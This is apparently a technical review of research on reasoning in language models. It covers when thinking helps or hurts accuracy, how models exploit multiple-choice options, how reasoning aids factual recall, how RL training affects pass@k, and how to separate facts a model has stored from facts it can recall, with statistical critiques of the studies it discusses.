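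On many other tasks, reasoning adds little. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) used models to predict how individuals had answered a survey. Turning thinking on changed accuracy by no more than 2 points, though each prediction took 3 to 21 times as long. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), which tests models on simple queries and reasoning problems, found that thinking models did much better on the reasoning problems but often wrote over 1,300 tokens of reasoning for a simple query. According to *Post-Reasoning* (2026), that benchmark has 72 domains in which thinking gives little or no benefit.

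### How long a task a model can do without reasoning

The gain from reasoning depends on both the direct score and the reasoned score, and direct scores have been rising. *Think Fast* (June 2026) measures this rise across 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on over 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks. The researchers used prompts and output limits to stop the models from reasoning before they answered.

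They summarise each model's results as a 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it would take a person, at which the model succeeds half the time. The usual way to find it is to fit a logistic curve to the model's right and wrong answers:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person would need to answer the question, $h$ is the horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly accuracy falls as questions get longer. The fit uses the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed answers most likely. If $h$ is three minutes and $\beta$ is 1, the curve gives 75% accuracy on one-minute questions, 50% on three-minute questions and 25% on nine-minute questions.

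GPT-5.5's horizon is about three minutes. Fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date gives an estimate of the doubling time. *Think Fast* estimates it at 373 days, or about a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. The ends of that interval correspond to growth of about 4.5-fold and 1.4-fold a year, so the data show growth, but its rate is uncertain.

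The human times are estimates, and errors in them affect the horizon more than the trend. If every estimate were twice the true time, GPT-5.5's real horizon would be a minute and a half, but the doubling time would be the same. The trend would be wrong if the errors varied with difficulty. For example, if the estimates overstated the times for long questions by a larger factor than for short ones, the horizon would seem to grow faster than it did.

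A second measure replaces human times with the number of reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, uses on a question. On this measure, GPT-5.5's horizon is about 1,500 tokens. *OptimalThinkingBench* found that many thinking models write nearly that much for simple queries, so a good part of o3-mini's reasoning may be unnecessary. The horizon therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.5 can do 1,500 tokens' worth of necessary steps at once.

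The researchers also dropped some questions, which would make the estimated horizon too long if those questions were unusually hard for their length, or too short if they were unusually easy. The answer format was unfamiliar to the models, which probably lowered some scores. A model trained to reason first may struggle to give only an answer, even when it could work out what the answer is, so three minutes may underestimate what GPT-5.5 can do without reasoning.

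These are direct answers in text, and first-token scoring could give different results. A written number can also take several tokens, which gives the model a few more forward passes than a single letter would.

### When reasoning lowers accuracy

Reasoning sometimes lowers accuracy on tasks that models already do well. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on the characters in a string, such as checking for a palindrome. With one solved example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 89.9% with thinking off and did worse with it on. Gemma 4 31B scored almost the same in both modes on four tasks where it was already close to perfect. *SyntaxBench* suggests that reasoning makes answer formats less consistent, so some of Qwen's losses may come from grading problems rather than mistakes in the reasoning.

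Reasoning also helps more with complex sentiment analysis than with simple sentiment analysis. *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) found that reasoning improved results in 12 of 14 comparisons on a test with many fine-grained emotion labels, but worsened them in 36% to 57% of comparisons on simpler tests.

Reasoning may also give a model more chances to build on bad information. In *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025), thinking raised a Qwen model's accuracy by 9.9 points and a Hunyuan model's by 13.0 when the prompt contained only the question. When the prompt also contained misleading information, Qwen's gain shrank to 2 or 3 points. With two pieces of misleading information, Hunyuan did worse with thinking than without it.

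Reasoning can also lead a model to answer a question it should have declined. When Zhao and colleagues increased the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20b on short factual questions, the share of all questions it got wrong rose by 25 percentage points. Of the new wrong answers, 95% were to questions it had declined at low effort. In one case, the model first declined to answer when a computer scientist had received an award. With more effort, it guessed 2005, wrote that it remembered a list confirming the date, and became more confident.

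A model may get a question wrong after reasoning even though it gets it right when answering directly, so a wrong reasoned answer doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. A tester who wants to know whether it has the ability should try both methods. But taking the better of the two scores on each question gives the model a second chance to guess correctly. It is safer to choose the better method for each kind of task on one set of questions and report that method's score on another set.

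### When the options supply part of the answer

Reasoning can raise a model's multiple-choice score even on questions it couldn't answer without the options. The model can rule out some options, or work backwards from each one to see which fits. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured this effect by giving 27 models questions from 15 benchmarks with and without the options.

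Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they could see the options before reasoning. Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with the options, but even OpenAI's o3 scored only 77.3% without them.

Some gain is inevitable, because a model that can't solve a question can still guess. If a model answers a share $A_{FT}$ of questions correctly in free text and guesses among $k$ options on the rest, its multiple-choice score should be $A_{FT} + (1 - A_{FT})/k$. Raman and colleagues define exploitation as whatever the actual multiple-choice score, $A_{MC}$, adds to that:

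$$E = \left(A_{MC} - \frac{1}{k}\right) - A_{FT}\cdot\frac{k-1}{k}$$

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly in free text and 85% when given four options. Guessing at random on the other 40% would raise its score from 60% to 70%. $E$ is the difference between this and its actual score of 85%, or 15 points. Reasoning models generally had higher values of $E$ than other models.

Part of this may come from the grading, because a program marked the free-text answers and any correct answer it failed to recognise would increase $E$. The printed prompt for the version with options also calls for only a single letter, so it's unclear how much the ordinary chat models reasoned in that version. But a model can answer some questions correctly without seeing the question text, which strict grading of free-text answers can't explain. On this test, reasoning models scored 12.6 points higher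 than the others.

Raman and colleagues tested how much the scores depended on the right answer being listed by replacing one option in each question with "No other option is correct". This replaced the right answer in a quarter of the four-option questions. When models were given only the options, the change cut the reasoning models' lead to 5.3 points. But they chose the new option 56% of the time, apparently because they treated the question as a trick, so the smaller lead partly reflects a new bias. When models reasoned about the question before getting the altered options, most scored 2 to 15 points lower than with the original options.

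Harder answer options don't reliably prevent models from guessing the answer without seeing the question. After correcting for chance, reasoning models were generally better at guessing MMLU-Pro answers from the options alone than other models were at guessing original MMLU answers the same way.

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when models saw the full question, and in 15 when they saw only the answer options. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, the school science benchmark, from the options alone.

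Balepur and colleagues then read 180 pieces of reasoning from three models. Some of it clearly relied on surface features of the test, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the model recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements or tried to guess the missing question. When it guessed the question on ARC, its guess matched the original in 83% of the cases where it answered correctly and 9% of those where it answered incorrectly. The researchers couldn't rule out that the models had seen some of the questions in training.

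A model that rules out "spiders eat grass" is using knowledge of biology, perhaps even the knowledge the question was meant to test. But if three options are clearly false, the model can choose the fourth without any knowledge of the fact it states. The score is then evidence of some knowledge of the subject, but not of knowledge of that particular fact.

Answer options can also lower the accuracy of reasoning models. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on stories about what one character thinks another believes. Removing the options substantially improved the scores of reasoning models, while Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. In an example from the paper, the model with options stopped following the story in order and searched for reasons to pick each choice.

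### Asking for a reason for every option

One response is to give a model credit only if it can explain its choice. In *Rethinking MCQ Benchmarks* (2025), Zhang and Nguyen of Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), tested 21 Claude, Mistral and Llama models on the 448 main GPQA questions and 500 questions about AWS. The models had to justify the option they chose and explain why each of the others was wrong. A Claude model compared each explanation with a reference, and the researchers took the majority verdict of three runs.

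Every model's score fell when a correct answer also needed a correct explanation. On GPQA, the drop ranged from 10.3 points for one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 26.3 for Llama 3.3 70B. On the AWS questions, it was 9.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 45.4 for Llama 3.3 70B. Some explanations showed that the model had reached the right answer by luck. In one, the model worked out the wrong product of a chemical reaction, but that product happened to contain the right number of oxygen atoms. In others, a model calculated a value that wasn't among the options and chose the nearest one.

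These drops don't measure how often models guess, because a model that chose the right answer and could prove it would still fail if it explained a wrong option badly. The drops also depended on prompting. Five solved examples with explanations reduced Llama 3.3 70B's drop on GPQA from 26.3 to 19.9 points. The smallest drops on both tests came from Claude models, which may have been helped by the use of another Claude model as judge. The choice of judge can't fully explain the results, however, because Claude 3.5 Haiku had the second-largest drop on GPQA.

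Zhang and Nguyen's test is better at finding unreliable right answers than at measuring knowledge. It also assumes that the explanation describes how the model reached its answer, but a model can choose an option for one reason and write down a different reason.

### Telling ability from test-taking

A more direct check is to measure the gain from reasoning twice, once with the options and once without. Suppose a model gets these scores on a set of four-option questions:

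| What the model sees | Direct | Reasoned |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options | 55% | 80% |
| Question only | 40% | 52% |

Reasoning adds 25 points with the options and 12 without them. Rearranging Raman and colleagues' formula splits the larger gain into two parts, where $\Delta$ means the change from direct to reasoned answers:

$$\Delta A_{MC} = \frac{k-1}{k}\,\Delta A_{FT} + \Delta E$$

Solving more questions without help accounts for $0.75 \times 12 = 9$ of the 25 points, and using the options better accounts for the other 16. A tester who saw only the top row would attribute all 25 points to a better ability to answer the questions.

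As with answer matching, this works only for questions that make sense without their options. Even then, some of the 16 points may come from real skill, such as checking a proposed solution to an equation. Finding a solution and recognising one are different abilities, and the tester has to decide which the test should measure.

If the test has to stay multiple-choice, the model can reason about the question before seeing the options, then pick one without further reasoning. Raman and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores remained a good proxy for free-text performance as long as all the reasoning came before the options. This is hard to arrange for reasoning models whose thinking can't be turned off, because they will reason again once they see the options. It was possible with Qwen3, which has a setting to turn thinking off.

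Testers can also check individual questions by removing the question text. In an example from Balepur and colleagues, the question asks which item best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat, and the options are "car engine", "refrigerator", "frying pan" and "glass bottle". Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine without seeing the question, because it was the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, the model chose the glass bottle.

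## How reasoning helps a model recall a single fact

With reasoning off, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answers that Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame in 2019. With reasoning on, it gives the correct year, 2018. The year is a single fact that the model either has stored or hasn't, whereas following six cup swaps or finding the last letter of Haryana's capital takes several steps. The model's written reasoning restates the question and plans a web search that the model can't run, but it contains no useful facts.

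The example comes from *Thinking to Recall*, in which Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested why reasoning helps with such questions.

### The same model with and without reasoning

Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which all let the user switch reasoning on or off. Each model has the same weights in both modes, so a difference between its scores can't come from a difference in stored knowledge.

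The researchers took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected set of hard factual questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, a set built from templates. The four templates they chose cover which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, who wrote a book, and whom a person is married to. These questions have many possible answers, which makes guessing harder. The models had no answer options and couldn't search the web. Each model answered every question 100 times in each mode, and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers against a reference.

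Reasoning raised pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct, for every model on both datasets. The improvement often grew with $k$, and reasoning nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's pass@k on SimpleQA-Verified at some values of $k$.

The widening gap suggests that reasoning made unlikely answers likelier, not just answers that were already likely. Suppose reasoning raises the chance of a correct answer from 5% to 40%. The gap in pass@1 is 35 points, but pass@100 is over 99% with or without reasoning. If reasoning instead raises the chance from 0.1% to 5%, the gap in pass@1 is about 5 points, but pass@100 rises from about 10% to 99%.

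To summarise a whole curve in one number, Gekhman and colleagues averaged the relative gain at each $k$, giving more weight to larger values:

$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{100} k \cdot \dfrac{\text{pass@}k_{\text{on}} - \text{pass@}k_{\text{off}}}{\text{pass@}k_{\text{off}}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{100} k}$$

$\Omega$ was higher for the weaker models, which Gekhman and colleagues interpret as a sign that those models hold more knowledge they can't readily recall. But $\Omega$ is a relative measure, so the same gain in points produces a higher value for a model that starts low. A rise of 10 points is a 50% gain for a model that starts at 20% and a 17% gain for one that starts at 60%.

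A few of the questions do need several steps, so the researchers checked whether these produced the gains. SimpleQA-Verified labels about 90% of its questions as single-step. The questions labelled as needing reasoning or several steps didn't benefit more than the rest, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro it wasn't clear that they benefited at all. However, these questions were too few to rule out a moderate difference.

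### Repeating "Let me think."

Since the reasoning about Pennington contained nothing useful, the extra tokens themselves may have helped. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original, and had the model answer again. These are the accuracies for a single answer:

| What comes before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
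|---|---|---|
| Nothing (reasoning off) | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| The model's own reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

The last row comes from a later experiment that left out 25 questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 39 from EntityQuestions. Even if the model had answered all of those correctly, the repeated phrase would account for about 60% of the gain in single-answer accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified and 75% on EntityQuestions. Across the full pass@k curves, the repeated phrase helped less than real reasoning.

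Having the reasoning mode on can't explain the whole gain. The model might work better in that mode, perhaps because it saw more examples of it in training, so the researchers tried a single "Let me think." with the mode still on. The longer version, which repeated the phrase, did better on both datasets. In the Pennington example, the model gave a wrong year after the single phrase and 2018 after the repeated one. That is weak evidence on its own, because the model might give either year if asked again.

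On SimpleQA-Verified, repeating the dummy phrase more times improved results, with some fluctuation, up to 2,048 tokens, but results declined at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. Like the rows of dots discussed earlier, the phrase adds no depth, and the experiment doesn't show what the model computes at those positions or why that helps it find a year.

### Giving the model its own facts

When a model reasons about a question that asks for a single fact, it usually lists possible answers, describes searches it would run, or recalls facts about the subject, rather than working through logical steps. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that these facts make the answer easier to recall, an effect they call factual priming.

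To test this, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract the facts from each piece of reasoning. A second step removed facts that only repeated the question, and a third removed any statement that linked the question to the correct answer or to the answer the model had given. They then switched reasoning off and put the remaining facts in the prompt.

A longer prompt might help by itself, so a control replaced the facts with "There is no factual information in the context.", repeated to about the same length. The facts worked much better than this control and recovered most of the gain in pass@k from full reasoning. Another version left reasoning on but replaced the reasoning text with the list of facts. On EntityQuestions, this matched full reasoning with far fewer tokens.

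In their worked example, the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for the name of the tenth King of Nepal. With reasoning off, it answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning on, it listed ten kings and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then deleted the statement that Birendra was the tenth king and gave the model the other facts with reasoning off, and it again answered Birendra. When they gave it meaningless text of the same length instead, it named Prithvi Bir Bikram Shah, the seventh king.

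The kings are a slightly unusual case of recalling a single fact. With the first nine in the prompt, the model only has to name the next king, which may be easier. The list also shows how the kings are being counted, which varies between sources. Ask Me About Nepal's *king birendra bir bikram shah dev* calls Birendra the tenth Shah king, while a profile on The Washington Times website, taken from Wikipedia, calls him the eleventh King of Nepal. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from clarifying the question.

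### When a recalled fact is false

The model may also recall something untrue. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check every extracted fact, then compared reasoning that contained at least one false fact with reasoning whose facts were all correct. They excluded reasoning with no facts or with facts that Gemini couldn't confirm or refute.

| Share of final answers that were correct | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
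|---|---|---|
| All recalled facts correct | 41.4% | 71.1% |
| At least one false fact | 26.4% | 32.2% |

Obscure questions could produce much of this gap, because a model is likely to get both the related facts and the answer wrong. The checker may also have widened the gap. It was instructed to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence, so a true fact about an obscure person could count as false. The researchers checked ten facts marked correct and ten marked false, and agreed with all 20 labels. That is reassuring, but ten correct labels out of ten in each group are still compatible with an error rate of up to about 26%.

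To control for question difficulty, they also compared answers to the same question. They kept questions with at least ten pieces of reasoning containing false facts and ten containing correct facts, and dropped questions that the model always or never got right. For each question, they plotted accuracy after false facts against accuracy after correct facts, then fitted a line. They argue that the slope should be 1 if false facts made no difference. It was 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions.

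But random error can also push such a slope below 1. An accuracy based on ten answers is imprecise, and error in the variable on the horizontal axis flattens a regression line. Suppose false facts have no effect, the questions' true accuracies are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each has ten pieces of reasoning with only correct facts. The expected slope of an ordinary regression line is then

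$$\frac{1/12}{1/12 + 1/60} \approx 0.83$$

where 1/12 is the variance of the true accuracies and 1/60 is the average variance from sampling only ten answers. With 50 pieces of reasoning per question, the slope would be about 0.96, so the effect of this error depends on how many each question had. The average difference in accuracy within each question would be a better test than the slope.

Even a clear difference wouldn't show that the false fact caused the wrong answer. A model that is already likely to name the wrong novelist may make false statements about that novelist's books and then give that novelist as its answer.

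The check might still help select better answers. In a simulation, keeping only reasoning that contained facts raised accuracy from 27.9% to 30.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 58.4% on EntityQuestions. Keeping only reasoning whose facts were all correct raised it further, to 31.3% and 59.8%. But this last step relies on web searches, which could also be used to find the answer directly.

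### Stored knowledge or better guessing

Gekhman and colleagues conclude that reasoning brings out correct answers that are "effectively unreachable" without it. In their experiments, "effectively unreachable" means that none of 100 direct samples produced the answer, which is compatible with a success rate of up to about 3%.

The sampling settings also affect which answers can appear. All three models used top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a set share of the probability. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share was 95% in both modes. For Qwen3-32B, it was 95% with reasoning on but 80% with reasoning off, as Qwen's developers recommend. Suppose a wrong answer's first token has a probability of 85% and the right answer's has 10%. The 80% setting keeps only the wrong token, so the right answer can't appear however many times the tester asks, while the 95% setting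 keeps both. Part of Qwen's large gain may therefore come from this setting rather than from reasoning.

A model can also find the right answer by luck in 100 attempts, even without answer options. If the answer is one of 50 plausible years, 100 random guesses would include it 87% of the time. Reasoning could raise pass@100 just by making the model's guesses more varied.

Better guessing could explain the higher accuracy of single answers, though more variety wouldn't. If the model recalls a musician's country and style, it may narrow the possible record labels to a handful. It is then using real knowledge about the musician, but it may never have stored the name of the musician's label.

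To check for varied guessing, one could grade the same 100 answers against a plausible wrong answer, such as a nearby year. If reasoning also made the model produce that wrong answer more often, part of the gain in pass@100 would probably be due to more varied guessing.

The extracted facts in the priming experiment might also reveal the answer. The main filter removed only statements that linked the answer to the question, so the answer could still appear in other facts. If the question asks who wrote a certain book, a fact about another book by the same author might remain. Gekhman and colleagues therefore also tested a stricter filter that removed every fact mentioning the answer. The benefit shrank, but the model still did considerably better with the facts than with meaningless text. The stricter filter may understate the effect, because it can leave the model with a list of wrong candidates.

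This leak affects only the explanation of why reasoning helps. In the main comparison between reasoning on and off, the model had no outside help, so anything it wrote came from its own weights.

Reasoning probably helps a model recall some stored facts, given the rise in single-answer accuracy and the controls for length. These results don't show how much of the gain at $k=100$ comes from such facts. In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, Calderon and Yona (2026) report that frontier models encode nearly all the facts tested but fail to recall many of them.

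### Does training extend what sampling can reach?

Earlier research on training found the opposite pattern. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes many solutions, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training on maths, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model given 128 attempts at each problem solved about 9% more problems before training than after.

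This doesn't contradict *Thinking to Recall*, because the two papers measured different things. Yue and colleagues measured the effect of training by comparing models before and after it, letting them write out their reasoning both times. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues measured the effect of the reasoning itself, without changing the models' weights.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the training mostly makes a model's existing solutions more likely. One piece of evidence is that the original model gave high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, although they tested this on only two problems. By contrast, they found that distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, raised the whole pass@k curve, so the model could solve problems that the original hadn't solved in the same number of attempts.

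In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) object that allowing many attempts rewards lucky guesses. One of their tests used a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers, and the untrained model solved every problem at least once in 8,192 attempts.

They propose measuring Cover@τ instead, which is the share of problems that a model gets right in at least a fraction $\tau$ of its attempts. If one model is right half the time on every problem, and another is always right on half the problems and always wrong on the rest, both have a pass@1 of 50%. At $\tau = 0.8$, the first has a coverage of 0% and the second 50%. Writing $G(\tau)$ for this coverage, Dragoi and colleagues show that

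$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,G(\tau)\,d\tau$$

For $k = 100$, about 95% of the weight falls on values of $\tau$ below 0.03, so pass@100 depends mostly on whether the model succeeds at least occasionally.

Before training with a common reinforcement-learning method, the model solved 14.9% of test problems in at least 20% of its attempts, and 1.1% in at least 80%. After training, those figures rose to 22.7% and 12.0%. The test covered five kinds of maths problem that differed from the training problems. Training therefore made the model much more reliable, even though the untrained model could do better with enough attempts.

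Guessing probably doesn't explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. They found the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test. They also read the reasoning for 25 school maths problems that the original model had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The original model could therefore solve some problems that it usually got wrong.

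*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting pass@k at several values of k from 1 to 256, because training can raise the score for one attempt and lower the score for 256. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims the opposite of Yue and colleagues, at least for curriculum training, which controls the order or difficulty of the training problems.

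### Training a model to recall

Reinforcement learning can also improve recall when the model writes no reasoning. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions directly, rewarding them only for correct answers. They removed test questions about any fact that appeared in the training questions, so the models couldn't learn the answers during this training. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 30.2% to 46.4%. Majority voting over 32 answers from the original models gave only small gains, and asking those models to reason gave smaller and less consistent gains than training.

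To see where the gains came from, the researchers sampled 128 answers to each test question before training. They then looked at the questions that the untrained model had got wrong with greedy decoding:

| Correct answers in 128 samples before training | Answered correctly after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6–13% |
| 9–16 | about 52% |
| 65 or more | about 84% |

The trained models often did as well with one or two attempts as the untrained ones did with 16 or 32. With 256 attempts, the untrained models could usually produce the same facts. As in Yue and colleagues' experiments, training mainly raised the probability of answers the model could already produce. The questions in the top row don't contradict this, because a model that gives the right answer 1% of the time has a 28% chance of never giving it in 128 samples.

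Such rare answers were also the most useful for training. Questions with no correct answer in 128 samples made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced about 83% of the full gain. A correct answer to one of these questions occasionally appeared during training, and the reward then made it more likely. On SimpleQA, where the models started at 3.6% to 5.4%, training made no meaningful difference.

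Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, used a similar reward but let the model reason first. They began by asking whether reasoning models already reason as well as they can about facts. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised recall by an average of 0.8 points across four models and two sets of questions. For gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, this was a small gain compared with the effect of reasoning itself:

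| gpt-oss-20b | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Empty reasoning | 45.2% | 24.6% |
| Ordinary reasoning | 60.1% | 30.7% |
| Reasoning with "think step-by-step" | 61.2% | 32.0% |

The same phrase lowered the maths scores of three of the models. Ma and Hewitt take this as evidence that training has taught models to reason well about maths but not about their own knowledge. GPT-5.2 is an exception, because the phrase raised its maths score from 90.4% to 91.6%, about as much as it raised its recall.

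They then trained gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA. The share of answers that exactly matched a reference rose by 27.1 points, from 36.5% to 63.6%. Much of this gain came from the model learning to give shorter answers in the expected form. With a more lenient measure, in which another model first extracts the answer, the gain was 9.9 points, from 60.1% to 70.0%. By that measure, the model also gained 4.2 points on Natural Questions and 2.1 on HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts. On SimpleQA it rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, an increase that wasn't statistically significant.

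The training didn't visibly improve the reasoning. Its average length rose slightly, from 94 tokens to 107, but in many of the cases where only the trained model was right, the model just stated the correct answer earlier. This would fit Yang and colleagues' finding that training makes reachable answers more likely. But Ma and Hewitt didn't report pass@k, so we can't tell from their results whether the untrained model would have found the same answers with more attempts.

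## Separating stored facts from missing facts by questioning

Sampling more answers can show that a model can produce a fact, but a model that never produces the fact may still have stored it. Calderon and Yona look for such facts by recreating the training text in which they probably appeared. If the model can complete that text but can't answer ordinary questions about the same fact, they conclude that it has stored the fact but fails to recall it. The "empty shelves" in their title are facts the model never stored, and the "lost keys" are facts it stored but can't recall. The method needs only the model's replies, so it also works on closed models.

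### Encoded facts and known facts

A fact here is a statement that links two things, a subject and an object, with the subject coming first in the source text. A direct question asks for the object, and a reverse question asks for the subject. For example, according to the Wikipedia page on the Scottish band Love and Money, three former members of another band, Friends Again, formed it with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The direct question asks who the bassist was, and the reverse question asks which band he formed with them.

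The model answers every question eight times. A grading model marks each reply as correct, incorrect, partially correct or "other", which includes refusals. The grade of question $q$ uses only the first two labels:

$$g(q) = \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct} + \text{incorrect}}$$

A fact counts as encoded if the grade is above 0.5 on at least one of two tasks that restore its original context. It counts as known only if the grade is above 0.5 on all four questions without that context, two direct and two reverse. The encoding tasks never allow thinking, because the model might then work out the answer from other facts. The four knowledge questions are asked once with thinking and once without, which gives five profiles:

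| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Either |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

Here is how the fact about Bobby Paterson would get its profile. The tasks are real, but the counts are invented.

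| Task | Without thinking | Grade | With thinking | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the page's text after "along with bassist" | 2 right, 3 wrong, 3 other | 0.40 | Not used | – |
| Read the same text, then answer a question about the bassist | 6 right, 2 wrong | 0.75 | Not used | – |
| Direct question, close to Wikipedia's wording | 7 right, 1 wrong | 0.88 | 8 right | 1.00 |
| Direct question, everyday wording | 6 right, 2 wrong | 0.75 | 8 right | 1.00 |
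| Reverse question, close to Wikipedia's wording | 3 right, 5 wrong | 0.38 | 6 right, 2 wrong | 0.75 |
| Reverse question, everyday wording | 4 right, 4 wrong | 0.50 | 5 right, 2 wrong, 1 partial | 0.71 |

The model fails the first task but passes the second, so the fact counts as encoded. Without thinking, it passes both direct questions but fails both reverse ones, since 0.50 isn't above the 0.5 threshold. The fact is therefore not directly known. With thinking, the model passes all four questions, so the profile is "recall with thinking". If it had failed even one, the profile would be "recall failure".

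The grade excludes partial and other replies, so a model that refuses seven times and answers correctly once gets a 1. This rarely matters for the stronger models, because such replies make up less than 5% of the total.

### Results on WikiProfile

The WikiProfile benchmark has 2,150 facts, each with the six tasks above and a multiple-choice version of each of the four knowledge questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages and wrote the questions. It also used Google Search to find questions with more than one possible answer, which the researchers discarded. They tested 13 models with and without thinking and collected about 4.5 million replies. GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 aren't trained to think before answering, so the researchers used a chain-of-thought prompt for them.

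These are the shares of facts with each profile for five of the models:

| Profile | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | 1.6% | 4.0% | 6.8% | 23.1% | 85.2% |
| Recall failure | 10.9% | 12.2% | 17.6% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Recall with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 17.9% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Direct recall | 72.2% | 61.6% | 56.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
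| Inference without encoding | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro encodes 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encodes 95%. The second and third rows add up to the share of facts that a model encodes but can't recall without thinking, which is 26% for Gemini 3 Pro and 34% for GPT-5. Even with thinking, they miss 11% and 12%. The newer GPT-5.2 does worse than both, encoding 92% of the facts, failing to recall about 36% without thinking and missing 18% even with it.

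In the Gemma 3 family, larger models directly recall a larger share of the facts they encode: about 6% for the 1B model, 24% for the 4B, 37% for the 12B and 47% for the 27B. Calderon and Yona nevertheless conclude from this family that making a model larger improves storage but doesn't necessarily improve recall. Recall failures do rise from 13.0% to 31.6% between the smallest and largest versions, but a model can only fail to recall facts it has encoded, and the largest version encodes five times as many.

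### How the scoring rules widen the gap

*When a Model Gets a Fact Wrong* (2026), a blog post about the paper, objects that testing storage loosely and recall strictly makes a gap between them inevitable. The effect can be large. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering correctly on every task about a fact, and passes a task by getting at least five of eight replies right. It then has a 59% chance of passing any one task. If the tasks are independent, it passes at least one of the two encoding tasks 84% of the time, but all four knowledge questions only 12% of the time. The fact would usually count as encoded but not known, even though no question is harder than any other. The effect is smaller if the model gets most questions either always right or always wrong.

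Calderon and Yona justify these rules by arguing that reproducing a fact in one context is enough to show storage, whereas knowledge shouldn't depend on a question's phrasing or direction. They also tried other thresholds, up to 0.99, and the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts but failed to recall many of them. Every version kept the "at least one" and "all" rules, however, so this check doesn't show how much of the gap between encoding and recall comes from those rules.

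GPT-5 passes both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encodes and both reverse questions for 74%. The table above implies that it passes all four for about 65%. It therefore passes only the direct pair for about 18%, only the reverse pair for about 9%, and neither pair for about 8%. If passing either pair were enough, the share of encoded facts that GPT-5 can't recall without thinking would drop from about 35% to about 8%. The lower figure is more relevant to someone who only wants the name of the bassist.

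Phrasing seems to matter less than direction. Calderon and Yona found no significant difference in 104 comparisons between wording close to Wikipedia's and everyday wording. But those tests compare overall success. If the model answered questions about some facts correctly only in one wording, and about a similar number only in the other, the totals would match even though all of those facts would count as unknown.

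### Does completing the text show storage?

The encoding tasks show the model a passage with a median length of 100 words, and it might infer the answer from the passage without having stored the fact. To prevent this, Calderon and Yona ended the passage before the answer appears, didn't let the model think before answering, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro reject facts that seemed easy to guess. One example in Gemini's instructions is an airline based in "Johannesburg, South Africa", where a model could supply the country without knowing anything about the airline.

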